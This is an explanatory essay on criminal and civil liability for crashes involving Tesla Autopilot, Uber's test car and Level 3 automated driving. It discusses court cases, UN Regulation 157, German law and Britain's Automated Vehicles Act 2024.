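American criminal courts usually require more than ordinary carelessness. The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the driver fell far below the standard of a reasonable driver. In a civil claim for compensation, the victim only has to show that negligence more likely than not caused the harm.

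### Three criminal cases

On the night of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg was walking her bike across the road, away from a crosswalk, and the car was travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h). According to Fox News, authorities said that Vasquez was streaming a show on her phone, and video from inside the car shows her looking down at the moment of the crash.

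Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She had told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", which amounted to saying that she had too little time to react. Her plea avoided a trial, where a jury would have had to consider how early a watching driver could have seen Herzberg on the dark street.

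The second crash happened in Gardena, California, on 29 December 2019. Kevin Aziz Riad was at the wheel of a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. The car left a freeway, ran a red light on a local street at 74 mph (119 km/h) and hit another car, killing two people (Fortune, 2023). A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes (The Truth About Cars, *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*).

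Aziz Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, accepting the conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison. CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail* reports that the judge gave him two years of probation, with 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work service, 100 hours of community service and a hospital and morgue programme. He later had to pay about $23,000 in restitution.

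He would have had difficulty arguing that he could not have taken over in time. According to Tesla's manual for the 2019 Model S, drivers should use Autopilot's steering only on highways and limited-access roads. If his manual had the same warning, he had a clear signal to take over when the car left the freeway, well before it reached the red light.

In the third case, from Japan, a Tesla Model X with its driver assistance on ran into a group of people who had stopped on the Tomei Expressway in Kanagawa after an earlier accident in April 2018, and killed one of them. The driver had dozed off. In 2020 the Yokohama District Court convicted him of negligent driving causing death and injury, and sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for five. We can't tell from his conviction whether an alert driver could have corrected the car, because a driver who dozes off can be blamed for what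 he did before he fell asleep.

### What these cases leave undecided

A plea settles one person's case without setting a precedent that other courts could follow. No jury weighs the defence, and no appeal court reviews it. A plea is also weak evidence of how good the defence was, because a defendant offered probation may well give up a good argument rather than risk seven years in prison.

Experts quoted in The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) saw the Gardena charges as a warning that drivers who rely on Autopilot could face prosecution.

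In JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, Koopman and the law professor William Widen write that holding the driver responsible in Tempe and Gardena was consistent with the few earlier cases. But they object that prosecutors ignored automation complacency as an excuse, though they think it may have helped both drivers avoid prison. If so, complacency affected the punishment but not the conviction, which is roughly right if a lapse is only partly excusable.

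Widen and Koopman also point out that an engineering label doesn't decide criminal liability. Uber described its car as Level 4, which in a finished product needs no human to intervene, but gave Vasquez much the same job as a Level 2 driver. A court could hold someone in a Level 3 car responsible for a crash even if the manufacturer had told them they could read a book.

None of the three was clearly a driver who watched the car and the road but ran out of time. Vasquez was looking down, the Japanese driver was asleep, and Aziz Riad never braked. This pattern probably reflects prosecutors' preference for cases they expect to win. The argument that the task was impossible is strongest for an attentive driver, and these cases offer almost no evidence of how a court would treat one.

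Criminal-law scholars have considered such drivers in more detail. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, reject the defence that nobody could have predicted what an intelligent machine would do. They argue that someone who knows a machine is unpredictable has to take care for that reason when using it. But they would hold an operator criminally liable only if the operator failed to take reasonable measures to control the risk.

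This approach separates foreseeing an error from being able to control it. A driver can foresee that the system will eventually make a mistake, but one who is watching the road and has only half a second to react has taken every reasonable measure and should go free. The Tesla built in 2014, which often missed vehicles moving suddenly into its path, could have put a careful driver in that position. A driver who watches a film has not taken reasonable measures, even if the particular error was unforeseeable.

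The approach is less helpful when a careful driver's mind wanders for a few seconds. If reasonable measures include never letting one's mind wander, the driver is guilty of failing to do something nobody can do for hours. If they include only what a person can choose to do, such as putting the phone away, stopping when tired and looking back at the road after a warning, the driver is innocent. The second reading better fits the purpose of criminal punishment, which is to condemn people for choices they could have made differently.

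### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil case in Florida, provides the fullest court record of a driver who relied on Autopilot. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S about 100 miles from his office in Boca Raton to his home near Key Largo. He was on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

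The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), written by Judge Beth Bloom, describes what happened next. Card Sound Road is a rural, two-lane road with little lighting. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph (100 km/h) while Autopilot kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, a dashboard message warned that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

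McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended in a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

McGee accepted that a driver watching the road would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), or 11 seconds away at his speed. A driver at that speed who reacts in 1.3 seconds and brakes hard needs about 84 metres to stop, so McGee could have looked down for several seconds and still stopped in time.

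He also knew that the car did not stop for stop signs, and drivers usually lack such specific knowledge. According to Tesla's post-trial motion (Tesla, 2025), he had driven this route dozens of times and agreed that the car had stopped at that sign only because he braked. Hardly anyone would doubt that a driver who did this in a hand-driven car was negligent.

McGee accepted that the car couldn't drive itself and that he was responsible for it, but he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. He seems to have known his duty without believing that much would go wrong if he neglected it for a moment, rather like the Volvo test drivers who had heard about their system's limits and still expected it to act.

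### How both can be at fault

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee had admitted responsibility and was therefore the only cause of the crash. She refused in June 2025. Under Florida law, an injury can have several legal causes if each contributed substantially, so McGee's admission that he had failed in his duty did not show that he alone was to blame.

McGee had to decide whether to reach for a phone at 62 mph, and could easily have left it on the floor, whereas Tesla had to predict what a large number of customers would do. Suppose, using invented figures, that drivers have a 1 in 10,000 chance on each trip of bending down for something at a dangerous moment. If 500,000 cars each make two trips a day, this will happen about 100 times a day. The manufacturer can therefore be almost certain that many drivers will do it, even though each of them could avoid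 it.

A jury doesn't contradict itself if it finds that a driver was careless and that the manufacturer should have expected such carelessness. The second finding depends on the first, because a manufacturer can hardly be at fault for failing to guard against careless drivers if no drivers are careless.

Tesla had records of how McGee himself used Autopilot, so it didn't have to rely on statistics. In the three months he had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often got around these "strikeouts" by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Despite having all this on record, Tesla had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot or given him more training.

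Besides showing that the company expected misuse, the victims had to show that the car was defective. Every carmaker knows that some customers will speed, and that knowledge alone doesn't make it liable. Florida uses two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Both tests measure a car against what was technically possible when the company built it.

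The victims also claimed that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla replied that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Judge Bloom thought the jury had to consider instead whether it was equally obvious that drivers couldn't rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Two days before the crash, Elon Musk had predicted that human intervention would soon make the car less safe. There was no evidence that McGee had heard this prediction, but the test was what an ordinary consumer would have understood.

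### The three missing features

The victims' lawyers argued that the Model S should have had three features, and Tesla answered each point in its motion.

| Missing feature | The victims' argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads | McGee would not have been relying on it on Card Sound Road | Of more than 70 models with driver assistance, only one had such a block, and it was a hands-free car |
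| A camera to monitor the driver | McGee would have been paying more attention | Only four cars had one, and McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds |
| Automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane | The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe | No car in 2019 would have stopped at that speed with the driver pressing the accelerator |

Tesla's strongest argument concerns braking. The company said that emergency braking systems in 2019 responded only to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane, because braking for objects outside the lane would have increased the risk of false alarms. The software that detected the Tahoe collected data for future features and could not control the brakes. One of the victims' experts said he had never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have activated.

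Tesla's defense of its driver monitoring is weaker. McGee was steering with one hand and searching the floor with the other, so the car's sensor detected a hand on the wheel but did not measure whether he was watching the road. A camera might have caught him looking down. Such cameras were rare in 2019, which is evidence that Tesla behaved like its competitors, but the whole industry may have been slow to adopt a useful device.

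The argument about unsuitable roads depends on what McGee would have done without Autopilot. The victims' experts admitted that he could still have dropped his phone, pressed the accelerator and missed the stop sign. Other drivers have run that stop sign without Autopilot. The experts thought he would probably have been more attentive if he hadn't been relying on the system. The studies of drivers who pay less attention as they get used to automation make this plausible in general, but they can't show what McGee would have done that evening.

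Judge Bloom let the jury decide, because the victims didn't have to rule out every other possibility. One of their experts also thought the stronger restrictions in Tesla's 2023 recall would probably have prevented the crash by suspending McGee from Autopilot that day. This seems to be the best causal argument, because it relies on his recorded behaviour that day rather than a guess about how attentive he would have been in a different car.

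Tesla's defence also depended on the claim that a driver can supervise Autopilot. The company told the court that an alert driver had "plenty of time and opportunity" to avoid the crash. The victims could accept that McGee could have watched the road and avoided the crash, and still argue that Tesla's design made him less likely to watch.

### What the jury decided

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) calls the verdict a major vindication of the victims' theory and a warning that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may fail with juries. But the strategy partly worked, since the jury assigned McGee most of the blame.

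Only about $43 million of the $243 million verdict against Tesla depends on its share of the blame. The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, and Tesla owes 33 percent of that, or $23.1 million. Tesla's share for Benavides's estate is $19.5 million, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). The other $200 million is punitive damages, which are meant to punish Tesla for its own conduct and do not shrink in proportion to its share of the fault. McGee had already settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum.

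An earlier jury cleared Tesla completely in a 2023 California trial over a fatal crash. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that Autopilot had malfunctioned and steered the car off course. Tesla blamed "classic human error" and presented testimony that the driver had drunk alcohol that evening, according to Fortune (2023). Marquette University Law School writes that the jury had no trouble clearing Tesla, but an observer quoted by Fortune took its long deliberation as a sign of doubt.

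The two verdicts are compatible. The California plaintiffs had to prove that the car had done something wrong, and evidence of a driver's mistake gave the jury another explanation for the crash. In Florida, the victims argued that Tesla had sold a system that encouraged drivers to be careless and did too little to stop them, so evidence of McGee's carelessness supported part of their case. It probably also mattered that Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise the system.

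### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the Florida verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Tesla maintains that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

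Business groups supporting Tesla argue in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that a reasonably safe car doesn't become defective because a reckless driver can misuse it. They also expect companies to add fewer safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for leaving out others. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responds that liability encourages companies to make safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026).

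The business groups' worry is reasonable if juries punish companies for failing to invent things. It is less convincing when the issue is an existing lockout that a driver could cancel by shifting into park. Tesla already had the data and the means to lock this driver out for longer, and doing so would not have made the car less useful to attentive drivers.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Florida allows them against a manufacturer only if it showed a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Tesla points out that in 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, on what Tesla calls materially identical evidence. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation,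 according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million.

If the judges remove only the punitive damages, Tesla will owe about $43 million and the jury's division of fault will stand. If they decide that McGee was the sole cause, manufacturers in similar Florida cases will have a strong defence whenever a driver admits to looking away. Neither ruling would decide whether an attentive driver could have corrected the car, because McGee was looking for his phone.

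## Which duties a person could meet

Courts have to apply drivers' existing duty, but lawmakers can replace it, and several have done so for cars with conditional automation. Under these narrower duties, the person in the driving seat may look away from the road but must respond to a signal from the car and, in some countries, to events too obvious to miss.

### Answering an alarm

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the approval of cars that keep themselves in their lane at up to 130 km/h. They may do so only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. While the system is on, it drives the car and must handle every situation, including its own failures. It must issue a takeover request when the person has to resume driving. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before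 the exit if nobody responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the system detects the event.

The table shows what happens at 108 km/h if the person does nothing. It assumes that the car holds its speed during the warning, then starts braking as early as the rules normally allow, at their normal limit of 4 metres per second squared.

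| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Issues the request, turns off films and other entertainment on its own screens, keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning more insistent | 120 m |
| 10 s | Switches on the hazard lights and starts to brake | 300 m |
| 17.5 s | Comes to a standstill | 412 m |

A car that can change lanes by itself may pull over before stopping. Otherwise, it stops in its lane. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately instead of waiting ten seconds.

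A ten-second warning helps someone in a Level 3 car more than someone supervising a Level 2 car, because the Level 3 car keeps driving in the meantime. In the earlier model, a Level 2 driver on the motorway has five seconds between the first sign that the car has failed to detect a stationary vehicle and the impact. Someone in a Level 3 car can safely take eight seconds to put down a book and look around, as long as the system can still handle the driving.

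The car must also handle sudden hazards. Suppose a van changes lanes and reveals a stationary vehicle 45 metres ahead of a car travelling at 108 km/h. A person who takes 1.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared hits the vehicle at about 102 km/h. An automated system that reacts in 0.3 seconds (an invented figure) and brakes equally hard hits it at about 65 km/h. Braking can't prevent this crash, but the system can make it much less severe, and the regulation requires it to brake as hard as necessary.

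The person has to remain available to take over. The car checks that they are in the seat with the belt fastened, and in any 30-second period it must detect at least two signs that they could take over, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it doesn't, it warns them, and after 15 seconds without a response it issues a takeover request. Someone who fell asleep just after passing these checks could travel for about a minute before the car stopped.

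The attention premise mostly doesn't apply to this duty, because a takeover request is designed to interrupt people. In their joint 2022 report, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, borrow SAE International's example of a person who notices a fire alarm without having monitored it. Mackworth's volunteers, by contrast, had to catch a brief, silent skip of a pointer. The knowledge premise also matters less, because the engineers, not the driver, have to work out when the car will need help. It seems fair to blame a healthy, wide-awake person who ignores a takeover request for ten seconds.

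### Germany's "obvious circumstances"

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers hand over driving to the car. According to the reinsurer Gen Re, the driver remains legally in control while the car drives, but may turn away. But Section 1b requires the driver to stay *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive, and to take over when the car signals them to. They must also take over immediately if they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system are no longer met.

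Drivers can easily act on something they have noticed, but a duty to act on what they "should notice" is harder to meet. The law firm Gleiss Lutz describes these as duties to monitor the vehicle, which is hard to reconcile with permission to look away. The Law Commissions report that when the upper house of the German parliament considered the bill, the examples of obvious circumstances included bad weather and important road signs. A driver reading a book will probably hear heavy rain, but will see a road sign only by looking out of the window.

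The clause could bring back the monitoring duty, depending on whom the circumstances have to be obvious to. If a court asks what would have been obvious to a driver who is reading, as the law allows, the clause adds little to the takeover request and almost anyone can comply. If it asks what would have been obvious to someone watching the road, the driver has to watch the road too. That would be worse than the Level 2 duty in one way, because drivers would be blamed for looking away when the law had said they could. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, another law firm, expected that the courts would have to settle the question and thought early buyers could face uncertainty.

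Even on the stricter reading, the clause seems narrower than the Level 2 duty. It refers to the conditions for using the system, roughly its operating limits, and not to every mistake the car might make. If the car fails to recognise a stationary vehicle on a clear evening on a suitable motorway, it is still within those limits, so a driver who was reading has arguably broken no duty. But according to a summary by the DPMA, the German patent office, the driver must take over whenever it seems necessary, which is a much broader duty. The clause also brings back part of the knowledge premise, since the driver has to know the limits and may have to decide whether a haze counts as fog.

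Other countries have listed the events that users should respond to. French law requires the user of a Level 3 car to respond immediately to police officers and to make way for emergency vehicles. Australia's National Transport Commission recommended that users "remain vigilant" for emergency vehicles and mechanical failures. Most people would hear a siren, but someone who is deaf or playing loud music might not. The Law Commissions feared that such lists would reflect what the car can't do instead of what an inattentive person can, so that people would take the blame for the system's failures. That would make the user a moral crumple zone, even though they are allowed to look away.

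### Britain's user-in-charge

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recommended that Britain have no such exceptions. Their first reason was the research behind the attention premise. Their consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes that research as robust and adds that monitoring is particularly hard for people who don't know what to look for.

The joint report also argues that once the law has told people they may divert their attention, it can't hold them accountable for failing to notice problems. The law therefore needs a sharp line between cars that require attention and cars that don't, even though the technology improves gradually. The commissions also wanted manufacturers to gain commercially from building a car that is safe without a human watching it. Manufacturers would not have that advantage if they could sell a supervised car as self-driving.

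The commissions would not require a person to respond to a burst tyre, although SAE International expects this at Level 3. They pointed out that 612 people died in US crashes involving tyre blow-outs in 2019, and that even fully engaged drivers tend to panic and brake hard. Someone looking up from a film would probably do worse, and the commissions thought the car could respond better.

Parliament largely followed this advice in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A car passes the Act's self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that depends on a supervisor fails this test, even if it rarely needs correcting. The government must also set safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

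The Act calls the person in the driving seat of such a car the "user-in-charge". This person is in a position to control the car but isn't controlling it. Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives, so they can't be prosecuted if it speeds or runs a red light. The immunity ends when the time allowed by a takeover request runs out. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls or leaving the car parked illegally. The user also loses it if they tamper with the car to make the system work where it isn't authorised.

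The immunity also does not cover the user's own condition, so a drunk user-in-charge can still be prosecuted for being drunk. A separate offence applies to anyone who uses the system when the state of the car would obviously make this dangerous, for instance because of a badly secured load. If somebody dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The offence depends on what a careful user would have seen when switching on the system. The Act is therefore broadly consistent with the moral argument about prior fault, because it punishes a choice that the person could have made differently.

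A user who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. The car's records should help, because Regulation 157 requires it to log when the system switches on or off and when it issues a takeover request. Such a log could settle whether a car was driving itself, which remained unclear after the crash in Fairfield because the only evidence was the driver's word.

The commissions had considered one further duty in their 2018 paper. Suppose a self-driving car is edging through a crowd and doesn't detect an injured person lying in front of it. Bystanders shout, and the user-in-charge understands but does nothing. The commissions asked whether doing nothing should be a crime if the user actually knew of the danger. People could meet this duty more easily than any of the others, since it requires neither watching nor foresight. The objections were that courts might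 start judging users by what they should have known instead of what they knew, and that hasty interventions can make things worse. The Act created no such offence, though morally the user should obviously stop the car.

These rules did not take effect immediately. The section that defines the user-in-charge was not in force when the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* received Royal Assent, according to an official copy of the Act from that August. The government also can't authorise a car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles. In May 2026 the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* still described a list of self-driving vehicles under older legislation, which suggests that the new authorisation scheme had not yet replaced it.

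### Who is liable while control changes hands

Widen and Koopman, in JURIST in August 2023, called on lawmakers to settle who is criminally liable when a car issues a takeover request. The law could make the person liable as soon as the car issues the request, or only after a grace period, such as the ten seconds in Regulation 157, which no US state had adopted. They also asked what should happen if the car hands over control in a position from which no reasonable driver could recover, and whether the manufacturer should be liable when the person is not.

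If liability began with the takeover request, the time premise would apply in full. Someone who was lawfully reading could become responsible for a crash two seconds later. A grace period prevents this, but it doesn't help a person who takes over after nine seconds and finds the car already heading for a wall.

The British Act deals with both problems.

| When the offence occurs | Can the user be prosecuted for the driving? |
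|---|---|
| The car is driving and has made no request | No |
| The car has made a request and the time has not run out | No |
| The user has taken over, but the car had already caused the problem | Only if the user then drove worse than a careful and competent driver could reasonably be expected to |
| The time has run out and the user has not responded | Yes |
| The same, but the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response, as its authorisation requires | No |

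The third row covers the wall. The Law Commissions first proposed a stricter defence, available only if a competent and careful driver "could not have avoided the offence". The Bar Council objected that even a competent driver doesn't always drive equally well. Others pointed out that someone who looks up to see an imminent collision will grab the wheel before properly understanding the situation. The commissions accepted these objections and asked instead what one could reasonably expect of a careful driver in the circumstances. This is close to how Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would treat a driver who had no real chance of avoiding the crash.

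Oddly, a user who does nothing throughout the warning keeps full immunity during that time, while one who intervenes after three seconds can be prosecuted for doing it badly. This slightly favours doing nothing, though the difference is probably too subtle to affect anyone in an emergency. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission discuss a 2018 draft of a uniform law for US states that was more generous to users who intervened. If a person took over to prevent a crash that the system was about to cause, the draft treated the system as still driving until the danger had passed.

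Widen and Koopman discuss the manufacturer's liability using the example of a car that runs a red light without issuing a takeover request and kills someone. In France, the manufacturer or its agent is liable for the system's offences and pays the fine. In Britain, each authorised car must have a company responsible for it, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a traffic offence. But Gless and Ligeti (2023), in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, note that several countries, including Germany, still reject the idea that a corporation can commit a crime. In those countries, excusing the driver may leave nobody to convict unless prosecutors can prove an individual engineer or manager guilty.

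The victim should still receive compensation. Under British legislation from 2018, if a listed car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays without anyone having to prove fault and may then recover the money from the manufacturer. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin wanted a similar separation of payment from blame.

### Warnings that are too short or never come

Ten seconds is enough time to grab a steering wheel, but it may not be enough to understand what is going on. Koopman writes that people who have mentally tuned out can easily need tens of seconds to become aware of the situation again. They may have to find out what the traffic behind them is doing, what the speed limit is, and what was on the signs they passed while reading. The Law Commissions declined to set a fixed time for this reason. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told them that the time should depend on what people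 may do in the car, since it is harder to stop watching a film than to stop eating a sandwich.

To give a longer warning, the car has to detect trouble from further away. At 108 km/h, it travels 900 metres in thirty seconds. It can give that much warning of a motorway exit or of roadworks marked on a map, but not of a load that has just fallen off a lorry. For surprises, the car has to be able to reach safety by itself, and a car that can always do this hardly needs the person. Reimer made a similar point to the commissions in 2018. Conditional automation assumes a system that can detect when it needs help and keep driving until help comes, but cannot reach a safe state alone. He suggested that this combination may be rare.

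Stopping also carries a risk, because a car that stops in its lane on a motorway becomes a stationary vehicle that the next car may fail to recognise. Hazard lights help, and the Law Commissions suggest that the road authority could close the lane at once. Even so, if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, stopping is much safer in a traffic jam than on a motorway at night.

Sleep is a harder problem than absorption in a film. The commissions recommended making it an offence for a user-in-charge to sleep, and keeping the ban on handheld phones until researchers know more about how people respond to takeover requests. But they also accepted that people become drowsier the less they have to do. This leaves a weaker version of the attention premise, that people may be unable to stay awake. Most people can stay awake on a half-hour commute, but fewer can on a long drive at night.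 Still, prior fault makes it easier to justify blaming people for falling asleep than for daydreaming.

It would be wrong to blame someone who has a stroke while the car is signalling them to take over. English law usually excuses a driver who could not have foreseen such an emergency, but the rules on which defence applies are strange. A diabetic who loses control after taking insulin without eating can plead automatism, because the insulin came from outside the body, while one who loses control after failing to take insulin may have to plead insanity.

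The more serious objection is that a silent failure produces no request for the driver to take over. Regulation 157 requires the system to recognise every situation in which it needs the driver, but that doesn't guarantee the system will. A Level 2 driver may at least be watching when the system fails, while a Level 3 driver may be reading, which is allowed at that level.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a supervised car makes one potentially fatal error every 15,000 km and its driver catches nine out of ten. One error then goes uncorrected every 150,000 km. If the driver starts to read and catches none, the car must make a tenth as many such errors to be as safe as before. So a manufacturer can't turn a Level 2 car into a Level 3 car just by adding an alarm and rewriting the manual. The narrower duty of responding to an alarm is fair to the driver whatever the error rate, but it is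 safe for everyone else only if the car rarely makes an error without detecting it.

### Giving the occupant no duty

Lawmakers can avoid the handover problem by making everyone in the car a passenger. Germany did this in 2021 with a law on vehicles that operate within a defined area without a human driver, according to the Library of Congress (2021). The British *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also provides for such journeys, with a licensed operator who must oversee each one and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. None of the four premises then applies to the occupants, because they have no driving duty.

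The company operating a car may give an employee the job of detecting problems from a screen, and the difficulties of supervision may then apply to that employee. Koopman describes a remote supervisor who watches ten vehicles at once, and whose employer could claim that the vehicles are merely Level 2. That supervisor would have all the difficulties of a driver in the car, but with ten vehicles and without feeling them move. The Law Commissions concluded that a car isn't driving itself if anyone has to watch it in real time, whether from inside the car or from an office.

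A remote worker can help a car that has stopped. The 2018 consultation paper describes a Nissan project in which a car that meets a police officer directing traffic will stop and ask a command centre for help. An employee looks at the video and tells the car what to do. This is again a duty to answer a request, but the car has already stopped, so a slow answer causes a delay instead of a crash.

The no-duty option is less convenient for passengers. These cars work only in approved areas and conditions, and if one stops, there may be nobody on board who can move it. The same paper describes a hypothetical day when a whole city's fleet breaks down after "the wrong sort of snow". An operator with staff and recovery trucks can deal with that better than a private owner, which is one reason the option suits taxi services better than cars that people buy and take anywhere.

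### What regulators now allow

Regulators have allowed conditional systems to do more over time. In 2018 the Law Commissions expected conditional automation to remain limited to slow, predictable settings such as motorway traffic jams, because they couldn't see how else a person who wasn't watching would regain awareness quickly enough to prevent an accident. Regulation 157 came into force in January 2021 with a top speed of 60 km/h. In June 2022 the UN forum adopted an amendment that raised it to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). The amended rules rely on the car, rather than the person, to prevent an accident.

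The Vehicle Certification Agency describes automated lane keeping as one of the first commercially available systems that let a driver safely hand over control. Widen and Koopman reported in 2023 that Mercedes-Benz was preparing to introduce a Level 3 car in Nevada and California. Ford and General Motors aim to introduce their own eyes-off systems in 2028.

Europe has tightened its checks on drivers of supervised cars, and the NTSB wants the United States to do the same, but drivers would still have a duty to watch.

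European drivers also face different duties in different countries. Gless and Ligeti point out that the EU has set common technical standards for Level 3 and Level 4 cars but, as of 2023, had no common rules on criminal liability. They argue that it should add some. A driver who crosses the Rhine from Strasbourg leaves France, which makes the manufacturer liable for the car's offences, and enters Germany, where the driver has to notice "obvious circumstances".

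In the United States, a company can avoid some regulation by giving its customers the harder duty. Many state laws on autonomous vehicles apply only from Level 3 upwards, so a company doesn't have to comply with them if it says that the driver must supervise, even if the car is much the same as one sold as self-driving. Koopman calls this the "Level 2 Loophole" and would close it by regulating the most capable Level 2 cars as autonomous vehicles, along with any car that someone can control remotely, whatever level the manufacturer claims.
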